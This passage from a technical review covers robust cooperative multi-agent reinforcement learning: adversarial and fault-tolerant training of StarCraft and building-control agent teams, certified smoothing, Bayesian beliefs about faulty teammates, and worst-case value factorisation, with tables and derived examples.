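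If the attacker learns too, the task keeps changing. Most methods alternate between training the team against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed team. In general, this process is not guaranteed to converge.

### Varying the number of adversaries

*Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to factorised teams with a method called RADAR. Each agent has two networks, a protagonist that works for the team and an antagonist that works against it. In each phase of training, the algorithm randomly sets how many agents are antagonists, and in each episode it selects which ones. It updates the protagonists in one phase and the antagonists in the next.

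The two sides have opposite rewards, so a single sum over all the agents would be useless, because it could always be zero. RADAR uses a separate VDN sum for each side. For the protagonists $P$ in a team of $N$, it is

$$\sum_{i \in P} Q_i(h_i, a_i) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{|P|}{N}\, G \right]$$

where $G$ is the protagonists' discounted return. The factor $|P|/N$ keeps episodes with few antagonists, where returns tend to be higher, from dominating the training. Phan and colleagues chose VDN over QMIX because a sum works for any number of agents and adds no parameters. They leave non-linear mixing to future work.

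Earlier methods fixed the share of adversaries in advance, and one of them had each agent assume that all the others were hostile. This can make a task so hard that the agents learn nothing useful. RADAR's sampling rule may also be harsh. It draws the share of antagonists uniformly between 0 and 1, then rounds their number up. A team of four therefore has one, two, three or four antagonists equally often (calculated here). If the implementation follows this rule exactly, the protagonists almost never train in a team without antagonists. In the A/B/C game, agent 1 would then meet only a hostile agent 2 and would have no reason to learn A.

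Even so, Phan and colleagues report that RADAR was competitive in ordinary cooperation and had better worst-case performance than other methods in two test domains. Their test scheme is also useful because it tests every method with the same partners and adversaries, taken from separate training runs, so no method faces only the opponents it trained with.

### A changing population of attackers

Real faults are often rarer and briefer than those in RADAR. Yuan and colleagues let their attacker change only a few actions per episode. Their training method, ROMANCE, is designed to stop the team from adapting to one particular attacker.

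An attacker with a small budget tends to spend it too early. ROMANCE discourages this by penalising attackers for departing from a reference policy that seldom attacks. It also rewards a group of attackers for being different from each other:

$$L_{adv} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{opt}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{div}$$

The first term trains each of the $m$ attackers to lower the team's return. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how much their choices of victim differ in the situations where they attack. ROMANCE also keeps an archive of strong and varied attackers from earlier in training and selects the team's opponents from it. Without the archive, the team could forget how to handle attacks it no longer faced.

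All the attackers use the lowest-utility rule, so they differ only in when and whom they attack. The team therefore doesn't train against faulty agents that cause harm in other ways.

*Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints* describes MARTA, which, like the method of Mguni and colleagues, uses a learned switcher to place faults selectively. A separate adversary then controls the failed agent, either at random or in the most harmful way. Together with a team of $N$ agents, the switcher and adversary make a game with $N+2$ players. The paper proves that a form of Q-learning converges to an equilibrium of this game, and reports better robustness in traffic, foraging and pursuit tasks. MARTA needs no change to the team's networks, so in principle it could train a VDN or QMIX team.

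### Training against attacks on the helpers

In WALL, Lee and colleagues train the team against their Wolfpack attack, which disrupts one agent and then the agents that help it. A prediction network estimates how much an attack starting at each of the next 20 steps would lower $Q_{tot}$, and the attacker favours the steps with the largest estimated drop.

They compared WALL with other ways of training QMIX. All the methods started from the same kind of QMIX team and trained for three million more steps. The table gives average win rates over six SMAC maps.

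| Training | No attack | Random faults | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| With random faults | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Against one learned attacker (RARL) | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Against several attackers (RAP) | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

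WALL did better than ROMANCE even against ROMANCE's own attackers, and its teams won slightly more often than plain QMIX teams when nobody attacked. In one 2s3z battle, the WALL units not under attack moved to protect those that were, and the team won. A plain QMIX team lost to the same kind of attack.

RARL, RAP and ROMANCE use increasingly varied attackers, and their results improve in that order in every column. But training with simple random faults gave a higher average against Wolfpack than any of the three, at 63.5 per cent, without reducing performance in normal play. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the lead over ROMANCE may not be reliable. Still, random faults are easy enough to use that a more elaborate method should be expected to outperform them.

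The comparison somewhat favours WALL. Lee and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well the trained teams withstood Wolfpack, whereas the other methods kept the settings their developers recommended. On 8m, WALL's teams faced eight attacked steps per battle in training but only four in the test. Teams learned less when the training attack hit too many marines or lasted too long.

WALL also nearly removed the differences between factorisations. Against Wolfpack, VDN had been 11 points ahead of QPLEX, but after WALL training, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX teams won 91.0, 93.4 and 92.6 per cent of battles. Under random faults, QPLEX had been about 16 points behind the other two, but after WALL training it finished between them. Since training doesn't change what QPLEX can express, its earlier weakness on these maps probably came from its utilities handling unfamiliar situations badly. QPLEX's best-reply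 problems in small games may still matter in tasks that depend more on same-step coordination.

### Learning to work without a teammate

WALL's attacker chooses actions by their learned value, and QMIX's values are unreliable for poor actions. The interaction-breaking method, IBAL, avoids values altogether. It tries to make one group of agents, $G_1$, independent of the rest, $G_2$. It measures dependence by mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

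$$I\big(\mathbf{o}'_{G_1}, \mathbf{a}_{G_1};\, \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \mathbf{h}\big) = I\big(\mathbf{o}'_{G_1};\, \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \mathbf{a}_{G_1}, \mathbf{h}\big) + I\big(\mathbf{a}_{G_1};\, \mathbf{a}_{G_2} \mid \mathbf{h}\big)$$

The first term on the right is large if the second group's actions affect what the first group observes next. The attacker lowers it by setting the most informative observed features to zero, which in practice hides the groups from each other. The second term is large if the groups' actions are closely linked. The attacker lowers it by replacing some of the first group's actions, which in StarCraft usually makes those units retreat.

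Lee and colleagues draw new groups for every episode. The first group has at most half the agents and is sometimes empty, so the team also trains without an attack. The attack becomes more frequent once the team wins at least 80 per cent of the time.

The training helps most when a unit is disabled for the whole battle. The table compares IBAL with plain QMIX, WALL and the best of the six other defences that Lee and colleagues tested.

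| Map and units disabled | Plain QMIX | WALL | Best other defence | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, one | 0% | 0% | 3.1% | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z, one | 5.2% | 37.5% | 55.4% | 93.5% |
| 2s3z, one | 0% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 81.7% |
| 8m, one | 13.3% | 25.4% | 22.3% | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z, one | 80.8% | 80.2% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| MMM, one | 51.0% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 92.7% |
| 1c3s5z, two | 35.4% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 71.0% |
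| MMM, two | 1.0% | 27.1% | 13.5% | 58.1% |

Disabled units closely resemble IBAL's training on the small maps (3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z), although the paper presents them as a test that IBAL did not train for. The first group on these maps has at most one unit, and when it has one, IBAL's settings make the attacker choose that unit's action at every step. In about half of the training episodes, the other units fought beside a teammate that they couldn't see and that didn't help them (inferred here from the settings). This training is useful preparation for a missing unit, but it makes the test results weak evidence that IBAL generalises to new faults. The results with two disabled units on the larger maps have the same limitation, because the attacker there can affect up to four units.

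The trained teams learned new ways to divide the work. On 8m, a healthy marine moved up to hold the front when an attacked marine became vulnerable. On MMM, when the attacker drove the healing unit away, wounded units walked to it for treatment and then returned to the fight.

IBAL doesn't need a factorised value. Under the interaction-breaking attack, MAPPO teams trained with IBAL won 97.4 per cent of battles on 3s_vs_3z, 95.3 per cent on 2s3z and 95.0 per cent on 8m, compared with 91.7, 78.7 and 88.4 per cent for QMIX teams. QMIX's restricted values could contribute to its lower win rates, especially on 2s3z, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

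### Training on wrong observations

When a sensor fails, the agent's own network can sometimes limit the damage by choosing the right action anyway. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, compared four ways to train for this:

- FGSM shifts every observed feature by a fixed amount, in the direction that most weakens the agent's preferred action.
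- Policy regularisation penalises the team if a small error could make another action overtake the preferred one.
- ATLA trains a second team of learners to produce the most harmful errors directly.
- PA-AD splits that job in two. One learner picks a harmful action for each agent, and a gradient method then looks for an observation error that triggers it.

For policy regularisation, let $a_i^*$ be the action that agent $i$ prefers under its correct observation. The penalty for each agent and observation is

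$$\max\Big\{ \max_{\tilde{o}_i}\, \max_{a_i \ne a_i^*} \big[ Q_i(\tilde{o}_i, a_i) - Q_i(\tilde{o}_i, a_i^*) \big],\ -c \Big\}$$

where $\tilde{o}_i$ ranges over the allowed errors. The penalty stops falling once the preferred action leads by $c$. This makes near-ties less common, and near-ties may be one reason why small errors do so much harm to QMIX teams.

Guo and colleagues tested every team against every attack on four small maps, with errors in all the agents' observations at every step. The table gives win rates averaged over the maps. These averages were calculated for this report.

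| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 99.5% | 1.3% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| FGSM | 94.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Policy regularisation | 83.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| ATLA | 85.8% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| PA-AD | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

ATLA was the weakest attack and the least useful for training, although in theory it should find the worst errors. It has to choose a change to every feature of every agent, and its training was unstable. PA-AD has much less to choose, and it produced both the strongest attack and the most reliable team. Policy regularisation could make a team worse in normal play. On 3m, the team trained with it won only 34 per cent of battles without an attack.

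These tests are harsher than breaking a single sensor, since every agent's observations are wrong. They also don't show whether healthy agents learn to compensate for one with faulty observations.

### What certified smoothing guarantees

A team can pass many tests and still fail against an untested error. Randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification, gives a guarantee for all errors up to a certain size. The agent runs its network on many copies of its observation, each with different random noise, and takes the action the network chooses most often.

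Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature, and the winning action gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. The same action then wins for every observation error whose Euclidean length is below

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This holds because an error of length $\epsilon$ can reduce the action's share to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon/\sigma)$, which is above one half as long as $\epsilon$ is below $r$.

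With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 95 per cent of the votes, the radius is 0.16. An FGSM attack that shifts each of the 80 observed features on 2s3z by 0.1 has a length of 0.89, far outside that radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a 97 per cent vote would cover the attack, but that much noise may make the agent's observations uninformative (all figures calculated here).

The certificate covers one agent's action at one step. It doesn't show that the action is good, and it gives no protection against a jammed motor. An agent with a memory also needs a certificate that covers errors in its earlier observations. If every agent's action is certified at every step, sensor errors within the radius can't change the course of the battle. But an agent can only estimate $p$ from a sample of votes, so a certificate can be wrong. If each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, five agents acting for 60 steps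 have up to a 26 per cent chance of at least one wrong certificate, assuming the certificates fail independently.

### Does a defence work against other attacks?

Researchers mostly test a defence on the attack it trained against, with new random seeds, so a high win rate may show only that the team has learned to handle that attack. The results in Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper allow a broader check. The table shows averages of those results over six SMAC maps, calculated for this report. In the FGSM column, the attack affects one randomly chosen agent at each step.

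| Training | FGSM | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| FGSM | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| ROMANCE | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| WALL | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| IBAL | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

The objection is partly right. FGSM training is the best defence against FGSM errors but adds only three points against ROMANCE's attackers. WALL's average falls from 92 per cent under its own attack to 14 per cent under the interaction-breaking one, and its result on 3m falls from 83.3 per cent to zero. These results agree with Li and colleagues' findings on quite different tasks.

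Some defences carry over to related attacks. WALL's teams handle ROMANCE's attackers better than ROMANCE's own teams do, probably because Wolfpack uses the same low-value actions as those attackers and applies them to more agents. WALL also helps against FGSM errors, which it never trained on. IBAL carries over furthest, but its broader training leaves it weaker than WALL against Wolfpack on four of the six maps.

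In 2025, WALL was the best defence on average against every attack in its paper, but a year later the same research group published an attack that defeats it. A future attack may also defeat IBAL. Both papers took their attackers from separate training runs. A stricter test would train a new attacker against the finished team, so that it could learn a harmful policy for a whole battle, like the one that made a Stalker hide until its team was nearly dead.

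### Keeping beliefs about teammates

All these methods rely on the agent's memory to infer what has gone wrong. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* makes this inference explicit. Each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial, and the others update their beliefs about its type as they watch it act. They can then cooperate with the teammates they trust and depend less on the rest.

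For example, suppose that two agents play the A/B/C game repeatedly and see each other's past actions (the example is constructed here). A healthy agent 2 plays A 95 per cent of the time and slips to B or C 2.5 per cent of the time each, while a faulty one always plays B. If one agent in ten is faulty, then after seeing a single B, agent 1 should believe that a fault has occurred with probability

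$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.025} \approx 0.82$$

The chance that agent 2 plays A next is then about 17 per cent, which is below the threshold of 3/8, so agent 1 should switch to B. If only one agent in a thousand is faulty, a single B raises the probability of a fault to 4 per cent, and agent 1 should keep playing A. After two Bs in a row, that probability is 62 per cent and switching is slightly better.

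A VDN or QMIX agent's utilities depend on its history, so it can learn the same rule if it observes its partner's actions and trains with realistic fault rates. A belief-based method handles the evidence of a fault separately from the response to it, which should make it easier to adjust when fault rates change. The Bayesian-game paper reports resilience in a matrix game, level-based foraging and StarCraft II, including against attacks on observations and attacks developed on other teams.

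An adversary may also have aims other than minimising the team's reward. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, allow for a continuous range of possible aims. Their method, BATPAL, groups adversarial policies by how a reference team performs against them. We think this might group an agent that delays the team with one that steals its resources if both do equal damage, even though the best responses to them differ. Kazari and Dán report that BATPAL did better than earlier methods under a wide variety of attacks.

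These methods address the cross-attack objection more directly than training against a stronger attacker does, because the team expects to be uncertain about what it faces. But they still depend on which types are included in training.

### When the fault occurs during training

The methods described so far assume that whoever runs the training controls the faults. An unplanned fault can distort the utilities of healthy agents too. The examples in this subsection were derived for this report.

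Suppose agent 2's motor is jammed on B throughout training in the A/B/C game, and the stored data contain its intended actions. All three intended actions bring the same reward, so agent 2 learns no preference among them. Agent 1 correctly learns to avoid A, but if agent 2 happens to play A after a repair, the team gets −12. If the data contain the executed actions instead, they include no examples of agent 2 playing A or C, so its utilities for those actions are arbitrary. Faulty episodes also remain in the data after the repair. With a store of 5,000 episodes, as in the WALL experiments, it takes 5,000 new episodes to replace them all.

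Training without a central computer adds another risk, because the agents must exchange numbers while they learn and a faulty agent can send false ones. If they all estimate the same quantity, such as the team's average reward, they can discard extreme reports. With honest estimates of 7, 8 and 9 and a false one of 100, the plain average is 31. Dropping the highest and lowest before averaging gives 8.5.

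This defence doesn't work directly for the utilities in a VDN sum, because each agent's utility measures something different and there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose that each agent reports the utility of its chosen action so that the others can compute the total. With two agents, agent 1 then learns

$$Q_1(a_1) = \mathbb{E}\big[ y - \hat{q}_2 \mid a_1 \big]$$

where $y$ is the training target and $\hat{q}_2$ is agent 2's report. If agent 2 inflates its reports whenever agent 1 takes a certain action, agent 1 learns to undervalue that action. In the game with X and Y, where both playing Y earns 8, random play gives agent 1 an average of 4.5 for Y and 0.5 for X. If agent 2 adds 5 to its report each time agent 1 plays Y, agent 1 comes to prefer X.

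Limiting the reports to a plausible range would help. Agent 2's honest utilities for X and Y also differ by 4, so a lie within that range could at most make agent 1 indifferent between its two actions. However, the team would need to know the honest range in advance, and would normally have to learn it from the same reports.

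## Factorisation under a worst-case environment

After adversarial training, a team can still lose to an attack it did not train against. Qu and colleagues instead change the training target to the value each joint action would have in the worst of many possible environments. If the real environment is one of these, the exact worst-case value is a lower bound on the action's real value. A faulty agent changes the environment its teammates face, so such a bound might cover faults too.

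### The robust joint value

The possible environments form an uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. Qu and colleagues start from the training environment $P^0$ and allow limited departures from it. If $Q_{tot}^P$ is the joint action-value under optimal play in environment $P$, the robust joint value over the set $\mathcal{P}$ is

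$$Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{P}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} Q_{tot}^{P}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

The set must be rectangular, meaning the environment can depart from $P^0$ separately for each joint history and joint action. It then behaves like an attacker who sees the joint action before acting, so randomising doesn't help the team. Qu and colleagues also assume that the agents' observations together determine the true state.

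Distributionally robust IGM, or DrIGM, is the IGM condition applied to this robust value. The agents' utilities $Q_i^{rob}$ must satisfy

$$\Big( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1^{rob}(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n^{rob}(h_n, a_n) \Big) \subseteq \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{P}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

If the set contains only one environment, this is ordinary IGM.

### When each agent guards against its own worst case

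Robust single-agent methods assign each action its lowest value over the uncertainty set. Qu and colleagues show with a small example that a team can't simply do this agent by agent. In the example, two agents each choose L or R (the actions are renamed here) in one of two possible environments.

| Agent 1 / agent 2 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L / L | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
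| L / R | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| R / L | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R / R | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The robust choices are L/L and R/R, which guarantee 0.7. In each environment, a sum of utilities reproduces the joint values exactly:

| Utility | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, L | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, R | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, L | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, R | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

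If each agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, agent 1 picks R and agent 2 picks L, which guarantees the team only 0.6. Each agent has compared one action's value in environment 1 with the other action's value in environment 2, although the team will face only one of these environments.

The individual worst cases aren't well defined, because a utility only ranks actions within one environment, so its minimum over several environments depends on arbitrary constants (this point is derived here). Adding 0.3 to both of agent 1's utilities in environment 1 and subtracting 0.3 from both of agent 2's leaves every sum unchanged, but the lowest values become 0.2 and 0.1 for agent 1, and 0.4 and 0.1 for agent 2. Both agents now pick L, which is a robust choice.

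### One shared worst case

Theorem 1 replaces the separate worst cases with a shared one. Given a robustly best joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, every agent's utilities come from a single environment that is worst for $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. Qu and colleagues state that these utilities satisfy DrIGM.

The theorem as printed needs a correction (checked here). In the example, L/L is worth 0.7 in both environments, so both are worst cases for it. But the utilities from environment 1 select R/L and those from environment 2 select L/R, and neither is a robust choice. When Qu and colleagues apply the theorem to the example, they take one agent's utilities from environment 1 and the other's from environment 2, so the agents don't share a worst case.

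The theorem does hold if the shared environment is worst for every joint action at once. A rectangular set always contains such an environment if the minima exist. The set in the example isn't rectangular, and making it rectangular adds a combined environment in which L/R is worth 0.4 and R/L is worth 0.6. The values in that environment are the robust values, so any utilities that satisfy IGM there also satisfy DrIGM.

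Theorem 2 states that if the joint value has the form required by one of the standard factorisations (VDN, QMIX or QTRAN) in every environment of the set, the utilities from the shared worst case satisfy DrIGM. A remark in the paper relaxes Theorem 1's matching assumption, so that IGM has to hold only in the worst environment.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the minimum of several sums need not be a sum. In the combined environment, agent 1 does better by matching agent 2's action, and no monotonic factorisation can express that dependence. With all four joint actions weighted equally, VDN's closest fit to the worst-case column is 0.6 for L/L, 0.5 for L/R, 0.7 for R/L and 0.6 for R/R. QMIX's closest fit is 0.4 for L/R and about 0.67 for the rest, and this fit requires agent 1 to prefer R and agent 2 to prefer L. Both methods therefore choose R/L and guarantee only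 0.6, even though they train on exact robust values (both fits are calculated here).

The worst-case environment can also be easier to factorise than the training environment. In a second example by Qu and colleagues, VDN can't represent the values in the training environment, but it can represent those in the worst-case environment, where every joint action is worth 0.4. DrIGM then accepts any joint action, including one worth 0.4 in the training environment when another is worth 1.0 there.

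Theorem 3 is the guarantee. If the real environment $P_{test}$ belongs to the set, then

$$Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{P}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \le Q_{tot}^{P_{test}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{h} \text{ and } \mathbf{a}$$

This follows from the definition, since a minimum is no larger than any member of the set. Both sides assume optimal play after the current step, but an operator needs to know how the trained team will perform. By the standard theory of rectangular sets, a team that follows the exact robust greedy policy earns at least the robust value in every environment of the set. A network's learned values may be higher than the exact ones, and the theorem doesn't limit this error.

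### The contamination target

Qu and colleagues derive training targets for two kinds of uncertainty set. In a contamination set, each transition follows $P^0$ with probability $1-\rho$ and an arbitrary distribution $\nu$ with probability $\rho$:

$$P_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}} = (1-\rho)\, P^0_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}} + \rho\, \nu_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}}$$

The worst $\nu$ always leads to the state with the lowest value. The worst-case expected value of the next state is therefore $1-\rho$ times its ordinary average plus $\rho$ times the lowest value of any state. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives this form for contamination sets in games.

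To remove the lowest value from the formula, Qu and colleagues assume a fail state, which pays nothing and which the team can never leave, such as a robot that has fallen and can't get up. If no state is worse, the lowest value is zero and the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma (1-\rho)\, Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{P}}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ contains each agent's highest-utility action at the next step. The only difference from the ordinary one-step target is that the discount factor is $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$.

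Earlier work on single agents found the same equivalence. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that a contamination set gives the same optimal policy as an ordinary problem with the smaller discount factor, and takes this as a sign that such sets have limited use. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead use the equivalence in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, because the shorter horizon makes robust training with safety constraints tractable.

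The change to the discount factor can be large. In the building-control task that Qu and colleagues use, each step lasts five minutes and $\gamma$ is about 0.997, which gives a planning horizon of about 288 steps, or one day. With $\rho = 0.1$, the horizon shrinks to about 10 steps, or less than an hour (calculated here).

### The total-variation target

A total-variation set contains every distribution that differs from $P^0$ by moving at most $\rho$ of the probability from some outcomes to others. With a fail state, the target is

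$$y = r + \gamma (1-\rho)\, \eta - \gamma \big[ \eta - Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{P}}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}') \big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. A separate network learns the number $\eta$ for each state and joint action. At its best value, $\eta$ marks the cut-off for the best $\rho$ of outcomes, and the target replaces those outcomes with the fail state.

For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability and $\rho$ is 0.2. The ordinary average is 7, and the contamination set lowers it to $0.8 \times 7 = 5.6$. The total-variation set moves a probability of 0.2 from the state worth 10 to one worth zero, which gives $0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$ (calculated here). The contamination set lies inside the total-variation set with the same $\rho$ (*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, 2021), so the total-variation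 set's worst case is never better. If the next state is certain, the two sets give the same target.

The fail-state assumption suits StarCraft, where a defeated team receives no further reward. It doesn't suit the building task, where the reward is minus a cost, so a state with zero reward would be the best state, not the worst. This mismatch doesn't change which joint action ranks first under the contamination target, because the term the assumption removes is the same for every joint action. The top choice is also unchanged under the total-variation target if $\eta$ may be negative. But the mismatch makes the learned values higher than the true worst case, so they aren't lower bounds unless the rewards are first shifted upwards (all derived here).

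### Building control and StarCraft

In the building task, each agent controls the heating or cooling of one zone and sees that zone's temperature but not the others'. The reward penalises energy use and deviation from the target temperatures. Qu and colleagues trained teams on weather from Tucson and tested them in other climates, another season, or both. They chose $\rho$ based on performance in Tampa and Honolulu. The table gives average scores over five training runs, on a scale where 1 means no penalty.

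| Training | Season: VDN | Season: QMIX | Season: QTRAN | Season and climate: VDN | Season and climate: QMIX | Season and climate: QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

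GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments. The total-variation target gave the best average in every column, although with VDN it barely beat GroupDR when both season and climate changed. The contamination target helped less and slightly lowered VDN's score in the new season.

Most of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. With both changes, QTRAN's gain of 0.079 is about 1.1 standard errors of the difference and QMIX's 0.042 is about 0.6, while VDN's 0.187 is about 3 (this report's calculation). The total-variation target cut cost by about 33 per cent for VDN, 23 per cent for QTRAN and 8 per cent for QMIX. Qu and colleagues also found that robust training sometimes improved results in the training environment.

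Qu and colleagues added random noise to every enemy position that the agents observed on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z. VDN and QMIX teams trained with the contamination target and a small $\rho$ won clearly more often than ordinary teams. As $\rho$ grew, the win rate first rose and then fell, which Qu and colleagues attributed to excessive caution. Since the target only lowers the discount factor, the teams could equally well be described as too short-sighted. An ordinary QMIX team with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$ would train on the same target, so the gain could mean that the baseline's discount factor was too high for noisy conditions.

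Theorem 3 probably doesn't apply to either task (an inference made here). Both kinds of set require the real transitions to overlap with the training ones by at least $1-\rho$. With continuous noise on enemy positions, an agent that sees an enemy has zero probability of receiving the noise-free observation, so no $\rho$ below 1 is enough. Noise also breaks the assumption that the observations determine the state. In the building task, New York's weather produces temperatures that rarely or never follow the same history in Tucson. The experiments are therefore evidence that robust training can help outside its guarantee, but they don't test it.

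### Does the set contain a faulty agent?

Suppose that at each step, with probability $\rho$, a fault replaces agent $j$'s action with $b$ (the analysis of teams in this subsection is derived here). The transitions become

$$\tilde{P}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}} = (1-\rho)\, P^0_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}} + \rho\, P^0_{\mathbf{h},(b,\mathbf{a}_{-j})}$$

The expected reward changes in the same way, as it did with the jamming motor in the A/B/C game. The new transitions belong to the contamination set, with $\nu$ equal to the transitions that follow from $b$, even if an attacker picks $b$ after seeing the whole joint action. But the robust target still uses the ordinary reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, so it leaves out the immediate loss of reward. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proved that randomly replacing a single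 agent's actions gives a robust decision problem in which both transitions and rewards change.

If the wrong action can lower one step's reward by at most $\Delta$, the value under the fault can fall below the robust value by up to $\rho\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum gap is $5\Delta$.

The earlier game with M and N, which pays 10 for M/M, 5 for M/N, 9 for N/M and 8 for N/N, shows the problem most clearly. It lasts one step, so the robust target is the payoff itself for every $\rho$, and the team plans M/M with a supposed guarantee of 10. If agent 2 slips to N half the time, M/M earns 7.5 on average, which is below the guarantee, and N/M is the better plan because it earns 8.5.

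Including rewards in the contamination would make the guarantee valid but would not improve the plan. The environment could then cause the worst outcome, a payoff of 5, with probability $\rho$ whatever the team planned. With $\rho = 0.5$, M/M would be worth 7.5 and N/M would be worth 7. M/M would still rank above N/M for every $\rho$ below 1, because the contamination set allows the same damage whichever action agent 1 takes. In the real game, agent 1 can limit the damage by playing N. The contamination target therefore gives the healthy agents no reason to close the response gap.

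A narrower set would let the fault change only agent $j$'s action. The value of a plan would then be

$$(1-\rho)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + \rho\, \min_b Q\big(\mathbf{h}, (b, \mathbf{a}_{-j})\big)$$

where $Q$ is the value of the actions actually executed, given that the fault may strike again later. In the example, this gives $10 - 5\rho$ for M/M and $9 - \rho$ for N/M, so the team correctly changes its plan once $\rho$ is above 1/4. In the single-agent problem of Tessler and colleagues, the second term doesn't depend on the planned action, because nothing of the plan remains when the fault replaces it. In a team, the healthy agents' actions remain, and they can be better or worse suited to the fault.

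Using a contamination set to cover several unreliable agents also greatly shortens the planning horizon. If each of eight agents slips independently 5 per cent of the time, at least one slips in 34 per cent of steps. Covering these slips requires $\rho = 0.34$, which reduces the horizon from 100 steps to about 3 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

A permanent fault is even worse. If agent $j$'s motor is jammed on $b$, every transition follows from $b$, whatever the agent intends. When the intended and executed actions lead to different outcomes, the set contains these transitions only if $\rho = 1$. At that value, the set contains every possible environment and the target reduces to $y = r$. The team then plans only for the current reward, and its guarantee includes no future reward. Even the current reward may be wrong, because it is the reward for the intended action.

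A small $\rho$ suits an agent that occasionally makes a mistake and then recovers, but not one with a rare, permanent fault. If an agent crashes in one episode out of 100 and stays crashed, the overall risk is low, but every later transition in that episode can be wrong.

### Separate sets for separate agents

To represent one unreliable agent, a set would have to distinguish between agents. Qu and colleagues use one set for the whole team and leave agent-wise sets to future work. They note that even with agent-wise sets, having each agent use its own worst case fails to give DrIGM, for the same reason as in their L/R example.

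Work on games already gives each agent its own uncertainty set. In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), every agent maximises its reward in the worst environment in its set. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), each agent guards against the combined uncertainty that all the other agents cause. We infer that this wouldn't let an agent identify which teammate is unreliable.

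When each agent has its own uncertainty set, factorisation is difficult because agents with the same reward can disagree about the best joint action, so their utilities no longer have a single joint value to match. In a simple example constructed here, one joint action earns 5 now and another earns 8 at the next step, with $\gamma$ close to 1 and a fail state. An agent with $\rho = 0$ values the second action at about 8 and prefers it, while an agent with $\rho = 0.5$ values it at about 4 and prefers the first.

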